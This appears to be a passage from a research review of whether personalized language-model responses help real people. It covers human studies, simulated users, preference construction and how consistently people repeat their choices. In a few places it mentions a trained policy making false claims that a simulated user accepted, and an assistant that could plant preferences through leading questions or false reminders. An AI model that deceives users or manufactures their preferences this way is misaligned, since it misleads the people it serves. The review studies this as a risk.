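The people in the human study could still have been choosing a better general style. A model that had learned only average preferences beat Llama 72.4% of the time with simulated users, which is more than FSPO achieved with people, but the human study didn't include that model. The fine-tuned model is a weaker check because it learned to write responses from many viewpoints, not to favour those that users liked on average.

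The researchers could have run a swap test like that of Ma and colleagues with little extra work. They had prepared responses in advance for all 512 sets of choices a participant could make across the nine pairs, so they could have shown some participants the response meant for someone who chose differently.

PReF has a different problem, which is that its responses may have won for reasons other than personalization. The system produced a pool of responses with random traits, such as formal and enthusiastic, and picked the one that best fitted the user. Each was a revision of the GPT-4o response it competed against. Shenfeld and colleagues did this to keep the two responses comparable, but a second draft may be better for any reader. The volunteers also had similar backgrounds, so a style that suited most of them could have won without individual adjustment. Comparing each volunteer's response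 with a revision chosen for another volunteer would have tested both explanations.

FSPO's result on PRISM's recorded choices looks stronger. Singh and colleagues report that it predicted 82.8% of held-back choices, compared with 61.7% for a model trained on everyone's choices. That would be excellent evidence of personalization if other researchers could reproduce it. For now it is an outlier, almost 12 points above LoRe's original 71.0%, and most methods score between 60% and 65%. A replication should take the examples and the test choices from different conversations, because two comparisons from the same conversation can contain the same response.

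### Do people prefer personalized responses in general?

A broader study, *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), is less encouraging. People rated 54.6% of personalized responses as no better than generic ones. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only slightly above the neutral point of the scale, and personalization worsened the responses of open models such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4.

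This doesn't necessarily conflict with a win rate of 68%. Suppose that people prefer the personalized response in 48% of comparisons, prefer the generic one in 12% and have no preference in 40%. If they must pick one and choose at random when they have no preference, the personalized response wins 68% of the time, even though they find it no better than the generic one in 52% of comparisons. PReF's volunteers could choose neither response, which counted as a tie, so this explanation applies more to FSPO.

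The same study found that every language-model judge rated personalized responses higher than people did. The best judge's ratings correlated with people's at only about 0.37. This is a reason to discount many of the simulated win rates, because a language model often played the user and picked the winner.

Developers who want a better human test could borrow the design of *PRISM-X* (2026), which brought back 530 people who had rated responses for PRISM. Each of them talked to four models side by side, four times. They ranked the models by preference and separately by how likely each was to have been personalized for them, which makes it possible to distinguish liking a response from finding it personalized. They also stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription, up to $10. The test is more demanding because a model has to use preferences people expressed in 2023 to personalize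 responses for them in 2025. Many participants had started using language models more often in the meantime, which could have changed what they wanted.

### How closely do simulated users match people?

The most direct comparisons come from tests of AI agents in which people and simulators do the same tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service requests. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote in too uniform a style and showed too little frustration or ambiguity, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulators also gave more positive feedback than people did.

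*Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that success rates with simulated users were too low on the hardest tasks and too high on moderate ones. With participants in the United States, agents succeeded 45.2% of the time, and the success rates with people and simulators differed by about 15 percentage points on average. On the hardest tasks, where agents never succeeded with simulated users, they succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On moderate tasks, where they succeeded about 60% of the time with simulated users, they succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. Subtracting a fixed amount from simulated results therefore wouldn't correct them.

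These simulators had an easier job than a model standing in for a particular person in a personalization study, which has to guess that person's tastes, because their task already specified what the user wanted. Singh and colleagues say their human study supports the use of simulated feedback, but they didn't simulate each participant and compare the simulated choices with the real ones. Tests of whether simulated users behave like real ones can also depend on language models. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) used language models both to simulate the users and to label the users' stances and reactions.

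Simulated users who cooperate too much probably make systems that ask questions look better than they would with real people. CAPE's simulated users answered every question, and the simulated user that accepted false claims from a policy trained with reinforcement learning did nothing to discourage them. PrefDisco's passive users may instead make questioning look less useful than it is, because a real person asked about jargon might add that they are frightened and want reassurance. Questioning made responses worse in 29% of the benchmark's results, but with real people that share could be higher or lower.

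### Do people agree on which criteria matter?

Li and colleagues' small check of PrefDisco's profiles suggests that a simulated user can also be wrong before the conversation starts. For each of 20 scenarios, three people labelled ten criteria that a language model had classified as relevant and ten it had classified as irrelevant.

Their agreement had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.463, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If they used the two labels about equally often, any two of them agreed on roughly 73% of the criteria. Li and colleagues reasonably call this moderate for a subjective task.

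The 61.5% accuracy against the majority vote is more worrying. This figure must describe the language model, because three people choosing between two labels agree with their own majority at least 67% of the time on average. The model disagreed with the majority on almost eight of the 20 criteria in a typical scenario. CAPE used simulated users from the same benchmark, so some of its score may come from satisfying preferences that few people would have in that situation.

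### Can a question create the preference it measures?

A deeper objection, from the psychologist Paul Slovic and others, is that people often have no settled preference for a simulator to copy. They construct one when asked, so how the question is asked affects the answer. In experiments with gambles, many people choose a likely small win over a long shot at a large one, but demand a higher price to give up the long shot, and neither answer is obviously their real preference.

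Feedback on language models has a similar problem. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compares ratings of single responses with direct choices between responses and finds that the two often conflict. Human annotators showed this conflict, and the rate hardly changed with a different group of three annotators. When one version of ChatGPT gave the feedback, the two conflicted in 56% of cases. A simulated user that seems consistent on one type of question may therefore contradict itself on another.

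*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) uses choice blindness to apply the objection to preference training. In choice blindness, people fail to notice that someone has secretly switched their choice, then justify the option they rejected. The paper cites earlier experiments in which people who had accepted a switched choice between faces carried the new preference into later choices, and in which secretly reversing people's answers about politics shifted how they intended to vote.

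An assistant could do this by accident. Suppose it asks a patient with no view on medical terminology, "Shall I use the proper medical names?" The patient says yes because that sounds like the responsible option. The assistant writes a technical answer, stores the preference and repeats it next time, and the patient comes to believe they like technical answers. Choice blindness also suggests that some real people would accept a false reminder such as "you mentioned that you prefer detail", as the simulated user did.

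More data doesn't necessarily fix this. Random mistakes tend to cancel out, but a leading question pushes people in the same direction every time. In one *Aligning to Illusions* experiment, targeted changes to the recorded choices did far more damage than the same share of random changes.

### How often do people repeat their choices?

Many preferences are still stable enough to predict. In the travel survey that Arcanjo and colleagues used, predictions improved steadily with more of a person's choices, which couldn't happen if people invented a new preference each time. But those choices came from a single survey. Someone who decides on the first question that price matters most may stick to that for the next ten and follow a different rule a week later.

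Asking people again after a delay is a better test. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people made 821 usable choices between pairs of responses and said whether the better one was "slightly" or "much" better. Ten of them returned after three days and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. Their "much better" choices were more consistent than their "slightly better" ones, which were so inconsistent that the researchers left "slightly better" choices out of their tests of reward models. Ten people are too few to establish a general rate, but the pattern suggests that strong preferences last longer than weak ones.

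Weak preferences would be inconsistent even if people didn't construct them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who picks a response with probability $p$ makes the same choice twice with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

With a reward difference of 2, $p$ is 0.88 and the person repeats their choice 79% of the time. With a difference of 0.5, they repeat it only 53% of the time, even though their underlying preference hasn't changed between choices. Inconsistency therefore can't distinguish a constructed preference from a weak one, but changing the wording of the question can. Suppose an assistant asks some users whether to include references and others whether to leave them out. People with a real preference should make the same choice whichever question they get, while those without one will tend to agree with whatever is suggested.

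People's inconsistency also limits how accurately any system can predict their choices. If people make the same choice 70% of the time when asked again, and aren't just remembering their first answer, solving the equation for $p$ gives a maximum accuracy of about 82%. Researchers would need to know the repeat rate for PRISM to tell whether methods that predict 65% of its choices are failing to learn people's tastes or are already close to the limit.

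### Which findings rest on real choices?

| Finding | Evidence from real people | Evidence from simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting to the individual adds little to a good shared reward | Recorded choices from PRISM and Community Alignment | Artificial users, to check that the method could detect strong tastes |
| Data from earlier users gives a better starting point than a language model's assumptions | Seven datasets of choices, six of them hypothetical | None needed |
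| Questions can reveal preferences that people leave out of a written description | The human tests of GATE and OPEN | Supporting tests |
| A few comparisons are enough to personalize responses | The small FSPO and PReF studies, and mixed results on PRISM | Most of the large gains |
| Which preferences go together matters more than which question to ask | None for assistants | CAPE |
| Questioning a user can produce a worse response than the generic one | None with the same test | PrefDisco |
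| Agents ask too few questions | None with the same test | iPrefBench |

A failure with simulated users is often more informative than a success. If an agent doesn't ask a cooperative user for the time of a dinner reservation, there is little reason to expect it to ask an impatient one. But when a system learns a simulated user's tastes from five answers, its success is partly due to the user's consistency, and often also to a judge that scores personalized responses too highly.

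The finding about correlated preferences most needs a test with people. It has some support from real choices about credit cards, which were predicted much more accurately after adding correlations from earlier users. But CAPE learned its correlations from profiles written by GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, which Li and colleagues selected at random for each step. These profiles may be more predictable than real people. For example, almost everyone in them who likes a conversational tone might also dislike formal definitions. Researchers could check this by asking a few hundred people to rate all 15 criteria for the same problem. If the ratings were only weakly correlated, asking about five criteria would reveal much less about the other ten.
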